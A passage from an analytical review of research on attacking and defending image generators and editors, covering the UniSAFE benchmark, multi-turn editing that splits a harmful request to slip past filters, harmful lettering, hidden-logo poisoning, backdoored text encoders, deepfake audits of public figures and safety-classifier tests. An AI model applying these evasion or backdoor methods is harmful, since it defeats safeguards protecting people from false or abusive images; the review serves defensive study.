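The editing results show the same divide. GPT-5 and Gemini have higher rates for single-turn and four-turn edits than for text-to-image, while all eight open models that can edit have lower rates for edits.

A likely reason is that only the commercial systems have filters to evade. Lee and colleagues found no working safety filter in any open model, so these models draw the harmful picture even when the request states the harm openly. A commercial filter can catch such a request. Spreading the harm over several harmless-looking inputs makes it harder for the filter to detect, but it also makes the picture harder for the generator to produce. The attacker gains only if this hinders the filter more than the generator. This explanation agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that deployed systems rely heavily on the wording of the instruction.

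GPT-5 still produced less harm than Gemini on every image task. Both were much safer when producing text than when producing images. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 8.1% of the time on average over the three tasks with text output and, by the table, 30.4% over the four with image output. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) compared 16 models, including ordinary language models, and, like *UniSAFE* from the same year, reported that unified models are less safe.

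The success rate for single edits was fairly even across the seven categories of harm. In the three systems that Lee and colleagues chose for this comparison (GPT-5, Gemini-2.5 and OmniGen2), it varied between categories by only about 9% of its mean, compared with 33% to 37% for the text tasks. In image generation, rates were highest for violence between people and for illicit or dangerous activities, and lower for sexual and disturbing content.

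### A safe picture or a failed edit

OmniGen2's rate of harmful results falls from 55.8% to 26.1% with two input pictures. Refusals can't be the cause, because the model has no filter and produced a picture every time. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often fail to interpret complex instructions and produce something arbitrary, which is usually harmless.

Another possibility is that some compositions might be badly designed, so that even a perfect generator would produce nothing unsafe. The commercial results make this less likely to be the full explanation. Given the same cases, GPT-5 produced harmful pictures for 34.8% of the compositions, even with refusals counted as safe. The harmful share of the pictures it drew must have been higher, at 38% or more by the arithmetic in the next part. OmniGen2 drew harmful pictures from the same material 26.1% of the time, so it was probably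 failing to carry out instructions that a stronger generator could follow.

Lee and colleagues offer some further support. Among the outputs that weren't refusals, open models had a lower share of highly harmful pictures than commercial ones in composition and multi-turn editing. But this pattern could come from either weak generation or caution. A more informative test would give the same models harmless compositions of equal difficulty and count how many they got right. A model that fails half of those isn't safe in any useful sense, and its success rate on harmful ones should rise as its editing improves.

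General editing skill doesn't fully explain the success rates, though. UniWorld-V1 scored slightly higher than BAGEL on a standard editing benchmark (3.26 against 3.20), but it had a lower success rate for both single edits (45.5% against 55.0%) and four-turn edits (36.0% against 60.2%).

The team also reports a correlation of 0.53, which it calls "strong", between a model's drawing ability and its success rate on image tasks. This is based on only four models, so the correlation would have to be about 0.95 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The success rates also cover different tasks for different models. Show-o's rate covers only text-to-image tasks, while UniWorld-V1's average includes composition, on which open models do badly.

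### Refusals

Commercial systems can refuse at the system level, where the service blocks the request and returns an error or nothing, or at the model level, where the model writes that it won't help. On text tasks, GPT-5's refusals were mostly model-level and Gemini's were mostly system-level. On image tasks, all refusals from both were system-level, which Lee and colleagues attribute to extra filters around image generation. GPT-5 refused more than Gemini on every task, and most of its safe results were refusals rather than harmless pictures.

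The two published scores put limits on how often each system refused. Everything that isn't harmful or harmless is a refusal, so the refusal rate is 1 − (m + g) − s. Since harmful pictures score either 2 or 3, s has to lie between

average risk rating − 3 × success rate and average risk rating − 2 × success rate,

and can't be below zero. For text-to-image, GPT-5 has a success rate of 0.264 and a risk rating of 0.78, so at most 0.78 − 2 × 0.264 = 25% of requests ended in a harmless picture and at least 48% in a refusal. For composition, the figures are 0.348 and 1.27. At least 1.27 − 3 × 0.348 = 23% of requests ended in a harmless picture, and at most 43% in a refusal.

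If the success rate counts refused requests in its total, as the risk rating does, GPT-5 therefore refused compositions less often than plain descriptions of the same targets. The 38% above assumes the lowest possible refusal rate for composition, which is 8%. If GPT-5 drew the other 92% of the pictures and 34.8% of all requests ended in harm, then 38% of the pictures it drew were harmful.

All 6,802 UniSAFE cases are designed to produce an unsafe output, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless edits GPT-5 would also refuse. A filter that indiscriminately blocked half of all requests would look good on it.

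### Does the model recognise its own unsafe picture?

A generator that can also read pictures could in principle inspect its own work. To find out whether such models know when they have produced something unsafe, Lee and colleagues ask each model to judge its own output and compare the answer with an external judge's. The self-awareness score is the share of outputs on which the two agree:

SAS = (1/N) · Σ 1[R(yⱼ) = S(yⱼ)]

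Here yⱼ is an output, R is the external verdict, S is the model's own verdict, and the bracket counts 1 when they match.

Suppose a model makes 100 pictures and the judge finds 40 of them unsafe. If the model flags 25 of those 40 and 15 of the 60 safe ones, the two verdicts agree on 25 + 45 = 70 pictures, and the score is 70%. A model that never flagged anything would still score 60% on the same pictures.

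Most of the leading models scored around 60% on self-awareness. If about half their outputs are unsafe, that is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. If fewer are unsafe, 60% could be worse than calling everything safe. GPT-5 had the lowest risk rating but a low self-awareness score, which Lee and colleagues read as a trade-off between safe generation and good judgement. The score is hard to compare across models because it depends on how many unsafe outputs each model makes.

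The team also concludes that models sometimes recognise harm internally but generate it anyway. The score doesn't measure how often this happens, because it mixes agreement on safe pictures with agreement on unsafe ones. The share of unsafe pictures that the model itself flags, 25 of 40 in the example, would measure this more directly. It would also show how much harm a generator could stop by checking its own picture before returning it.

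### UniSAFE can't isolate backgrounds

The instructions that Lee and colleagues gave the scenario-writing model list several methods for compositions, including background modification, which places the subject in an unsafe setting. For single edits, the methods include moving the subject to a restricted area. Other methods swap an object or change what a person is doing.

The paper and its appendix break the results down by task, model, judge and category of harm, but not by method. A background edit and an object swap can each be classed as a single edit or a composition, so no success rate in UniSAFE measures background edits alone. The appendix works through three unsafe image targets in full. In all three, the single edit changes the subject or what the subject wears, and only one of the compositions moves a figure into the setting of another picture.

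A further difficulty is that a trigger, by definition, must be a violation on its own, as a knife attack is in any room. In the mayor's picture, only the combination is a violation. UniSAFE divides the harm between the inputs, but most of the finished pictures probably contain some element that a filter could flag without considering the rest. An output filter that did well on UniSAFE might still miss the courtroom picture.

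### Spreading a change over several turns

In a multi-turn edit, the generator draws a picture from a text, and each later instruction changes the latest version:

x₁ = G(t₁), then xₖ = G(xₖ₋₁, tₖ) for k = 2, 3, 4.

A filter that reads only the current instruction can't identify "the room" or "the other man", so it may allow an instruction to move one man closer to the other. A filter that compares each picture only with the previous one can miss a large change made in small steps. The picture at the start of each step has also passed the previous check, so a system may treat it as safe.

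If a text filter blocks any instruction that it estimates has at least a 50% chance of having a harmful aim, four instructions at 30% each would all pass. If the estimates were independent, the chance that at least one of the four had a harmful aim would be 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%, so a filter that tracked this combined chance would stop the conversation. But it would also block a designer who had made 20 innocent edits at 5% each, because the combined chance would then be 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

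An output filter has an easier task, because the last picture contains all the visible harm, however many turns led to it. The filter needs the history only when the picture alone doesn't reveal the problem. In the mayor's case, the earlier versions could help by showing that the trial began as an ordinary portrait.

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, reports an early test of the method. The researchers split up requests that safeguards would block as single prompts. They got past the safeguards of four commercial services in over 60% of cases, compared with 14% for other methods.

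UniSAFE shows a much smaller effect. Four turns raised the success rate by 2.3 percentage points over a single edit of the same target, for both GPT-5 and Gemini. With 781 targets, sampling error alone is roughly 1.6 points on each GPT-5 figure. When GPT-5 nano was the judge, the results for both systems were slightly less harmful after four turns than after one edit. One possible explanation is that UniSAFE's single edits already disguise the harm, so extra turns add less disguise.

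Four turns also gave the open models more chances to go wrong. SEED-X's rate fell from 44.4% on single edits to 23.0% over four turns, although the four-turn rate ranged from 2.2% with one judge to 39.0% with another. Repeated editing has another drawback for someone who wants a picture of a particular person, because an editor that redraws the whole scene may alter the face a little at every turn and gradually lose the likeness.

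Lee and colleagues always start the four turns from text, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when a user uploads a real portrait and changes its surroundings step by step.

### Audits with real people and places

Journalists and watchdog groups have tested deployed services with real people. Their samples are small, but their tests cover the name filters and provider policies that a benchmark of mostly anonymous people leaves out.

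The closest to a background edit is a test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Its researchers asked six image and video generators to show 15 public figures at the scene of a protest, which makes 90 combinations. Neither a protest nor a public figure is harmful alone, so any harm here is contextual. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) gives the results:

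- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, refused none of the 15.
- Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. Both Grok and Meta AI tried to draw Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, but failed to get a likeness.
- ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the figures.
- Sora, OpenAI's video app, produced a person only when the request tagged a likeness that the person had chosen to share.
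- Gemini had been among the most restrictive, but after a new release that October it allowed realistic pictures of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and others.

Grok and Meta AI did not refuse the request for a picture of Mamdani, but the likeness failed and neither produced the harmful picture. Counting only refusals would class this request as allowed. UniSAFE contains a similar case.

Two months later, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, tested Nano Banana Pro, the successor to the Gemini generator in UniSAFE. They work for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They asked the generator for a picture supporting each of 30 false claims that had spread that autumn. It refused none of the requests, nine of which involved public figures. The audit also covered invented events in real places, such as people tampering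 with a ballot box in Pima County, Arizona.

None of the 30 requests was refused, but the true refusal rate for claims of this sort could still be several per cent. If the rate were 10%, a set of 30 requests would produce no refusals about 4% of the time. For the nine requests with public figures, even a rate of 28% would produce no refusals about 5% of the time.

For three of the claims, Nano Banana Pro added convincing details that nobody had asked for. It put a real presenter in a news broadcast and named a company's chief executive in another picture, though the requests named neither person. A text filter that looks for names could have found the two commentators mentioned in the broadcast request, but only a check on the finished picture could have caught the presenter and the chief executive.

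NewsGuard ran a smaller comparison in February 2026, asking three generators for pictures of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with each of five politicians. Grok Imagine produced all five, according to AFP's *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds,' study says* (2026). Geo News' *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', says study*, which carries the same agency report, adds that Gemini refused only the picture with Trump and ChatGPT refused all five. The pictures showed Epstein and the politicians at parties, on a private jet and on a beach.

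These refusals seem to depend on the combination as well as the name. Gemini had drawn Trump in a false news broadcast two months earlier, so unless Google had changed its rules in between, it wasn't refusing every picture of Trump. ChatGPT's stated reason was a rule about sexualised depictions of real people, which might not stop a non-sexual picture such as a mayor on trial.

Services also restrict misleading pictures of people more effectively than those of places. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) ran 40 prompts about the US election on four generators and got misleading pictures in 41% of runs. For prompts about voting itself, such as discarded ballots or riots at polling stations, the share was 59%. Pictures of candidates were harder to get. A rule against depicting named politicians doesn't cover an invented scene at a real polling station with nobody famous in it.

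Audits go out of date quickly. In August 2024, NewsGuard found that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 declined to show Trump at a rally, but by October 2025 its successor in ChatGPT would draw about half of the Tow Center's figures. Services can also become stricter. Princeton SPIA's *Moderating Text-to-Image Content* describes how researchers sent a fixed set of requests to three services around the 2024 US election. One service went from no moderation of politicians to blocking nearly all such pictures. Another quietly rewrote requests to avoid politicians' names. An auditor who counts only refusals would miss that safeguard, because the user still gets a picture.

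The result can also depend on how the auditor reaches the model. AI or Not (2026), which sells tools for detecting AI-made content, asked 16 image models for fake identity documents and got them in 69 of 75 attempts. Two models refused in their consumer apps but complied through the developer interface. The company has an interest in alarming results, and forged documents aren't background edits, but the difference between app and developer interface could affect any of these tests. Lee and colleagues ran GPT-5 through the developer interface, so their refusal rates may not match what a ChatGPT user would get.

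Some reports give too little detail to calculate a rate. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes a test by WIRED in which ChatGPT and Meta AI refused to put celebrities into abusive scenes, while Gemini refused one request and produced another picture. The article doesn't give the number of attempts.

An audit can show that a service, with its filters in place, would make a specific false picture on a given day. UniSAFE can't show that for a picture of a real mayor. But the auditors chose their requests by hand, mostly to be provocative, and didn't grade the results on a common scale or test matching harmless requests. So if a service refused none of the requests, the audit can't show whether its filters are weak or it deliberately allows pictures of public figures.

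In the published accounts, auditors also describe the person in words and let the generator draw a face it can already produce. It may not be able to draw a local mayor this way, so an attacker would have to upload a portrait, and the instruction would then need no name. A generator that refuses to draw the mayor by name might still edit the portrait. Yang and colleagues uploaded pictures to deployed services but recorded only whether the services accepted them. To test such attacks, an auditor would have to upload portraits of consenting people, request ordinary settings that would be damaging if viewers believed the images, and grade both the likeness and the scene in the results.

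## When the user asks for a harmless edit and someone else steers the result

The mayor's press office may ask for an ordinary picture and still get the wrong one because of the words it wants on a sign, a logo hidden in the picture it uploads, a change to that picture's exposure, or a model that someone has altered. Researchers have tested all four, but none of the image tests starts from an ordinary uploaded photograph.

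### Lettering that changes the scene

Suppose the office asks for a banner behind the mayor that reads "Flood Relief Fund". The edit should leave the street as it was, but the generator might also flood it. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this rendered-text semantic leakage, which means that words intended only as lettering change the rest of the picture. In one of their examples, a request for a bus-station sign about a brown leather suitcase also produced a suitcase.

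Such a request has three parts: a description of the scene (m), instructions about the lettering (c) and the words themselves (r). The text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, processes them together:

y = encoder(m, c, r)

Every patch of the picture can then depend on all of y. Some earlier systems for drawing text also received a mask or a position for the letters. In current generators, only the quotation marks and the instructions around them set r apart, and nothing limits r's influence to the patches where the letters go.

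Li and colleagues examined half-finished pictures from one open model, FLUX-2-dev, and found that the scene took shape before the letters became legible. The similarity between the scene and the words peaked at step 20 of the denoising, while the lettering kept improving until about step 30. In a few pictures with leakage, attention maps also linked the words to an object outside the lettering, such as a dog. The words seem to help determine the scene before the lettering is legible.

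Some services also have a language model rewrite the prompt first, which gives the words a second way to affect the scene. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 copied words from the lettering into the description of the scene in 67.5% of 120 requests with harmful lettering.

### Measuring the leak

The team wrote 60 goals, each a visible change that lettering might cause. Half concern one part of the picture, such as a dog or a red jacket, and half concern the whole picture, such as a beach at sunset, a watercolour style or a view from above. The team worded each goal in three ways and put each wording into two scenes, one where the change was plausible and one where it was less plausible. That makes six pictures per goal and 360 per model.

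A program blurs the lettering in each picture, or covers it if it is still readable, so the judge can't just read the words. The judge, a vision-language model, answers two questions about whether the goal appears in the rest of the picture. Each answer has a score from 0 to 1, and the goal counts as leaked if

(s₁ + s₂) / 2 > 0.5.

| Model | Average score | Goals that leaked at least once in six tries | New settings that leaked, out of 12 |
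| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.727 | 98.3% | 11 |
| Nano-Banana-2 | 0.669 | 98.3% | 11 |
| FLUX-2-dev (open) | 0.644 | 95.0% | 12 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 0.535 | 91.7% | 12 |
| LongCat (open) | 0.382 | 71.7% | 11 |
| Z-Image-Turbo (open) | 0.379 | 78.3% | 9 |

The last column covers goals that replace the setting, which is the closest match to a background edit. Across the six models, 66 of 72 (92%) leaked, but these results come from only 12 new settings.

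The last two columns count a goal as leaked if at least one of six tries leaks. If each request had an independent 30% chance of leaking, 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88% of goals would leak at least once, which is close to the six-model average of 88.9%. The six-try rate matters for an attacker who can keep trying, while a press office that makes one request faces the single-request rate. The average scores suggest that the single-request rate is above 30% for most of these models.

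The scene descriptions alone don't explain the leaks. When the team kept the scene and changed the lettering, none of the average scores for the original goals exceeded 0.5. A second measure uses CLIP to compare the words with the picture:

leakage = similarity(words, own scene) − average similarity(words, same scene with other lettering)

This measure was positive for all six models, at 0.052 to 0.078, but it agreed less well with human ratings than the judge's scores did. Two of the authors rated 1,440 pictures from the open models, but none from the commercial systems. They confirmed 97% of the leaks that the judge reported, and the judge detected 82% of the leaks that they saw.

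Leakage can happen even when the model draws the text correctly. In strong leaks, the commercial systems drew the key words correctly 92% of the time, so the user gets the requested sign but the scene is wrong. The open models drew them correctly only 24% of the time. In the other cases, the words were misspelt or missing, and sometimes the object appeared in the picture instead of its name on the sign.

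These ordinary tests involve no attacker. A third party could exploit the effect by supplying the words, for example a sponsor's slogan for the mayor's banner, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. They also generated every picture from text alone. The rates may not apply to edits, where the uploaded photograph also influences the scene and might keep the street dry.

### Harmful lettering and a partial fix

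In a separate test, the team put harmful descriptions in the lettering and kept the rest of the request harmless. The attacker writes the whole request in this case, so the user isn't innocent. After GPT-5.4 rewrote the prompts, four open models produced unsafe pictures 52.5% of the time on average, compared with 34.5% for openly harmful prompts rewritten the same way.

Most of that gap seems to come from the attacker's extra effort. A search program could revise a lettering request after getting feedback on the first picture, while the openly harmful prompts were not revised this way. Without the feedback, the lettering requests produced unsafe pictures 37.9% of the time. The absolute rates are also uncertain. On a sample of 560 pictures, one human rater called 38% unsafe and another 53%, while the automatic judge flagged 33%.

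The team's fix, selective semantic masking, relies on the scene forming before the letters. It identifies the numbers in the encoding that matter most for the words, blanks them for the first 20 steps, then restores them so the model can draw the lettering. On FLUX-2-dev, this cut leakage by a third, from 97.5% to 65.0% of 120 requests with harmful lettering. The share of words drawn legibly barely changed on those requests, but it fell from 98.5% to 95.0% and from 93.7% to 86.7% on two ordinary text-drawing tests. The larger drop was on pictures that contain several pieces of text.

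Masking requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted service can't apply it. A provider could instead tell the rewriting model to ignore what the lettering means. With an open model, Qwen3-30B, as the rewriter, this instruction cut the share of prompts with copied words from 77.5% to 47.5%, but the share of unsafe pictures fell only from 80.4% to 72.5%. The image model still receives the lettering itself, which seems to be enough to produce unsafe pictures.

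### A hidden logo that appears after the edit

*Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* (Sun, Hon and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who creates a picture with one service and edits it with another. The attacker runs the first service and hides a faint logo in the background of every picture it returns. When the user asks the second service, which is honest, to add a car, the car may have the hidden logo on it, even though the user named no brand.

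The hint in one part of the picture affects what appears in another. Sun and colleagues attribute this to image editors that process and regenerate the whole image even for a small request, so a faint pattern anywhere in the input can influence a new object.

The researchers tested four brand logos (Apple, Mercedes-Benz, Chanel and McDonald's) and two designs of their own, a flower and Mount Fuji. The logo's colour values differed from the surrounding ones by only 2 on the usual 0-to-255 scale. For each logo, the researchers took 100 pairs of requests from an existing collection, each pairing a request to create a picture with a request to edit it. A vision-language model then checked the edited picture for the logo.

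With the attack, the logo appeared in 52.3% of pictures edited by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 36.5% of those edited by GPT Image 1.5, compared with an average of 2.7% without it. Brand logos worked better than the team's own designs, perhaps because the models had learned to associate the brands with products.

The team chose requests that suit the logo, so these rates apply only to such edits. In an earlier trial, the Mercedes-Benz logo appeared 45% of the time when the edit added a car and 4% when it added a bag. If one edit in ten added a car and the logo appeared in the rest as often as it did with bags, the overall rate would be about 8% (0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 4%).

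The attack also needs a plain background, since a faint logo is easily lost among other details. The attacker's service therefore steers its generator towards simple compositions. A portrait against a studio backdrop would presumably carry a hidden logo better than the mayor's portrait in front of a flag.

Sun and colleagues call the logo nearly invisible based on a formula for the smallest difference people notice, but they did not test the pictures on human viewers. By that formula, colour differences of 1 or 2 were invisible for all six logos and differences of 4 or more were visible.

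In a second version, the attacker publishes an altered image generator that embeds the logo itself, and the user runs it on their own computer. The logo then appeared in 44.2% of Gemini's edits and 43.2% of GPT's. According to the team, these rates apply when the altered model had managed to embed its logo, so the share of all its pictures would be lower. Their headline figure of 32.2% counts only successes in which the embedded logo was also invisible by the formula.

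The hidden patterns were all harmless, so the experiment produced unwanted content but nothing unsafe. Sun and colleagues think the method could also produce unsafe content, but they didn't test this. They also didn't measure changes of setting. The closest case is the Mount Fuji design, which was meant to give an added mountain a flat, snowy top.

Their defence redraws the background before the edit. A segmentation model finds the plain areas and a small inpainting model repaints them, so the defender doesn't need to know which logo to look for. With the defence, the logo was absent from 87.4% of pictures in the first version of the attack and 92.3% in the second. But about half of Gemini's edits lacked the logo even without the defence. If the defence tests used Gemini, the team's default editor, the defence cut the logo's appearance rate in the first version from 52.3% to 12.6%, still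 well above the 2.7% without an attack. Repainting also alters a real photograph before the user has asked for any edit, which would not be worth it for a press office that wants to keep the original room.

### Changing the odds in a whole-image editor

An older experiment changes how often an editor gets a face wrong. SDEdit, from 2021, turns a rough painting into a realistic picture by partly covering it with noise and redrawing all of it, much as Wang and Cullina's attack does with a photograph. The same painting can therefore produce different faces, some of which don't match it. *FOOLSDEDIT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave SDEdit only paintings of women, and an average of 17.42% of the results were male faces.

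The team then tried to make such errors more common. Their attacker alters the painting before the editor receives it and uses the editor's internals to choose the alteration. Faint pixel noise had little effect, probably because SDEdit adds much stronger noise of its own. Uneven exposure and motion blur worked better. They change the broad pattern of light and dark, which survives the added noise and guides how the editor generates the whole face.

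Zhou and colleagues used 120 paintings from each of two face collections and generated 100 pictures from each painting. The attack moved the gender balance by 14.23 percentage points on one collection and 20.11 on the other, compared with 6.53 and 4.12 for the best pixel-noise attack. In the paper's opening example, the attack raised the share of male faces generated from a painting of a woman from 10% to about 80%, but this is far from typical, since on average more than 70% of the pictures still matched the painting's gender after the attack.

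The attack also changed apparent age and race, but very unevenly. Paintings of Black faces shifted by 27.40 points towards white, while paintings of white faces shifted by 5.60 points the other way. The team suspects that the editor's training pictures were skewed towards white and young faces. The same kind of classifier, based on CLIP, was used to guide the attack and measure the results, so some of the reported shift may be classifier error.

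All the results were ordinary faces, unwanted but not unsafe. The experiment didn't measure backgrounds, but it is relevant to background edits because they must also keep the person recognisable.

### Tampered models

An attacker can also alter the generator to produce unsafe pictures, as two papers show, though neither attack was aimed at backgrounds. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that a request for a photo of a cat produced hateful memes. Twenty poisoned examples were enough for every meme they tried, and five for some. The effect spread to prompts about dogs, and even trucks and airplanes. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) instead changed the text encoder's code so that a hidden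 trigger in a harmless prompt pushed Stable Diffusion and FLUX towards nudity or violence.

The altered encoder works differently from text steering, because it changes the model's internal numbers directly:

h′ = h + T · v

Here h is the encoder's internal representation of the prompt, and T is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker computes v beforehand from the average difference between prompts with and without the unwanted concept. The prompt never mentions nudity or violence, so a filter that checks for such words won't flag it. The same kind of filter can detect the words in leaking lettering because they are still in the prompt.

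### Unsafe or only unwanted

| Source of the change | What the attacker controls | Result | Was the background the target? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lettering, ordinary tests | Nothing | Unwanted objects, settings and styles | In 12 of the 60 goals |
| Lettering, harmful tests | The whole request | Unsafe pictures | Not reported separately |
| Hidden logo | The first image service or its model | Unwanted logos and shapes | No |
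| Exposure and blur | The input painting | Unwanted gender, age or race | No |
| Poisoned generator | Fine-tuning | Hateful memes and other unsafe pictures | No |
| Altered text encoder | The model's code | Nudity or violence | No |

Unlike a malicious user, an innocent user has a reason to check the finished picture and reject it if something is wrong. The press office would reject a hateful meme at once, but it could more easily miss a flooded street behind a flood-relief banner. In two studies, the effect was strongest where the user is least likely to notice it. Li and colleagues found more leakage when the lettering suited the scene, and Sun and colleagues found that hidden logos appeared mostly on related products.

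## Detecting an unsafe setting, and detecting that it was edited

A newspaper that receives the picture of the mayor on trial needs to know whether it is harmful and whether someone edited it. For many pictures, the two answers are unrelated. An unedited war photograph may be too violent for a service to show, and the press office's picture of the mayor in a park is edited but harmless. For the courtroom picture, the two questions are linked, because it is harmful mainly if it is false.

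Researchers have mostly built separate tools for the two questions, and they have rarely tested either kind on backgrounds.

### Filters that learned from photographs

Many image filters in use when generators became popular had learned from ordinary photographs. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 pictures, half from the web and half AI-generated. They scored each classifier by

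F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe, and the recall R is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags. These are some of the results for sexual content:

| Classifier | Training pictures | F1 on web pictures | F1 on generated pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
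| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |

Classifiers did better on the kind of picture they were trained on. But the two halves of the collection also differ in content, so the team ran a small controlled test. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint photographs that the filters had classified correctly as oil paintings, at six strengths, and also rearranged the photographs into grids. After they removed variations in which the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. The filters generally made more mistakes as the painted style got stronger. Repainting is a non-localized edit, though not a background edit, and here it was enough to hide content that the filters had recognised in the original photographs.

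GPT-4V, the strongest classifier in the test, had almost the same overall score on both halves (0.712 and 0.707). But on generated pictures, its scores changed in the two categories closest to the mayor's picture, falling from 0.827 to 0.422 for deception and rising from 0.605 to 0.909 for political content. The human labels are also uncertain, since the annotators agreed only moderately. All these classifiers are now old, and the results mainly show that a filter may not work as well on generated pictures as on photographs.

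### One small change that flips the answer

A filter can do well on a mixed collection of pictures by recognising typical unsafe scenes. *SAFETYPAIRS* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge notices the one detail that makes a picture unsafe. The team made a safe version of each unsafe picture they took from the earlier LlavaGuard collection. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a short instruction to remove the problem, and the editor FLUX.1 Kontext carried it out. GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about the result, such as whether a child was still holding a cigarette.

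The automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest by eye, so about 22% remained, or 1,510 pairs.

Eight vision-language models then judged each picture against a written safety policy. None got more than 76% right, where guessing would get 50%. The most common mistake by far was to call both pictures in a pair safe. GPT-4o flagged only 39% of the unsafe pictures. Its precision was 75%, so it also flagged 13% of the safe ones. It therefore got both pictures right in somewhere between 26% and 39% of pairs.

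Helbling and colleagues report that accuracy is about 5 points lower on the pairs than on the original LlavaGuard pictures, but their table shows drops of 0.2 to 5.0 points, averaging 3.3. The models also did poorly on LlavaGuard, so the close resemblance within pairs explains only a small part of their errors.

The prompt that SafetyPairs uses to write edit instructions allows only local changes, such as removing an object or altering its appearance, and forbids changes to the scene's perspective or composition. None of the nine categories of harm covers false pictures of real people. A judge could therefore score perfectly on SafetyPairs and still miss a background edit that falsely places a real mayor in a courtroom.

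### A matching test for backgrounds

The same idea would work for settings. An experimenter would keep the subject's pixels fixed, change only the surroundings, and check whether the judge's answer changes when it should. One pair isn't enough, because a judge that flagged every courtroom would pass, so a better test uses two subjects and two settings. The policy would forbid false pictures of officials on trial. Both subjects could be consenting volunteers, and the experimenter would tell the judge in a note to treat one as a serving mayor and the other as an actor in a television drama.

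| | In a park | In the defendant's seat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mayor" | Allowed | Forbidden |
| "Actor" | Allowed | Allowed |

Write F for the share of pictures that the judge flags in each cell. The useful measure is

[F(mayor, court) − F(mayor, park)] − [F(actor, court) − F(actor, park)].

A perfect judge scores 1 − 0 = 1. A judge that flags every courtroom, or every picture of the mayor, scores 1 − 1 = 0. The score is high only if the judge uses the combination of person and setting.

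The same editor should produce all four pictures. In SafetyPairs, every safe picture is edited and every unsafe one is an original, so a classifier trained on the pairs could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of safety, which would make it unreliable for checking edited pictures. Helbling and colleagues found that training small classifiers on these pairs helped when examples were few, but they tested the classifiers on ordinary LlavaGuard pictures, which wouldn't reveal this flaw.

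### Giving the judge more context

Fu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *PRJ*, tried to supply context through text. PRJ stands for Perception-Retrieval-Judgement, after its three stages:

1. A vision-language model writes a caption for the whole picture and lists its features.
2. The program looks up the caption, and each feature separately, in a database of harmful content.
3. It turns the matches into scores and adds them up.

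The total is

0.6 × (score of the caption) + 0.4 × (sum of the scores of the features).

Fu and colleagues give the example of a red armband, which may be harmless in one setting and a hateful symbol in another. But their design is weak at detecting this sort of harm. A politician's face, a wooden bench and a judge's robe are each harmless, so looking them up one at a time should find nothing. Only the caption can describe the combination, and the captioning model may leave it out.

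Across six generators, PRJ flagged between 72% and 81% of the pictures. Q16, an older classifier, flagged 64% to 73%, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 21% to 43%. PRJ is reported to beat Q16 by more than 10 points on average, but the difference in the table is 9.0. PRJ is slower, taking 8.7 seconds per picture compared with 3.1 for Q16.

As in UniSAFE, every request was meant to produce a harmful picture, so the results can't show whether the extra context made PRJ a better judge or only a stricter one. PRJ flagged any picture that scored above zero. Some of the pictures may have turned out harmless, and the test would have counted it as a success when PRJ wrongly flagged them.

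The generators themselves don't look like better judges, since most leading models scored only around 60% on UniSAFE's self-awareness test.

### Harmless pictures that become harmful as a set

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, studied sets of pictures that are harmless individually but can be unsafe together. Their opening example has scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest an overdose. They built 1,434 unsafe sets, most of them generated, and matched them with an equal number of safe ones. They used 287 of each for testing.

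| Judge | Unsafe sets flagged | Safe sets flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moderation, pictures joined into one | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4, pictures joined into one | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.4, separate pictures | 75.6% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, separate pictures | 94.1% | 32.8% |
| MiShield-8B, trained for the task | 92.0% | 9.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 found the most unsafe sets but also flagged a third of the safe ones. MiShield-8B, a small model that Lv and colleagues trained, had the best overall accuracy at 91.1%. Its training sets were made the same way as the test sets, which probably helped. On two outside collections of single pictures, including UnsafeBench, it did about as well as the large commercial models. The commercial models also had an advantage, because GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini supplied some of the labels when all three agreed.

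A background edit puts the harmful connection in a single picture, such as one showing the mayor in the defendant's seat. The judge can see the connection but may not be able to tell that it is false. With a set of pictures, the viewer has to put the harmful story together, and the judge must first decide whether the pictures belong together.

Unlike a finished edit, a collage of a portrait and an empty courtroom doesn't show the person on trial. GPT-5.4's fall from 75.6% to 58.5% therefore measures the effect of putting pictures in a collage, which may also make each one smaller, and doesn't predict how the model would judge a finished edit. The results are more relevant to a check that blocks a request before the generator draws anything, because that check receives the portrait and the courtroom as separate pictures.

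### How a program locates an edit

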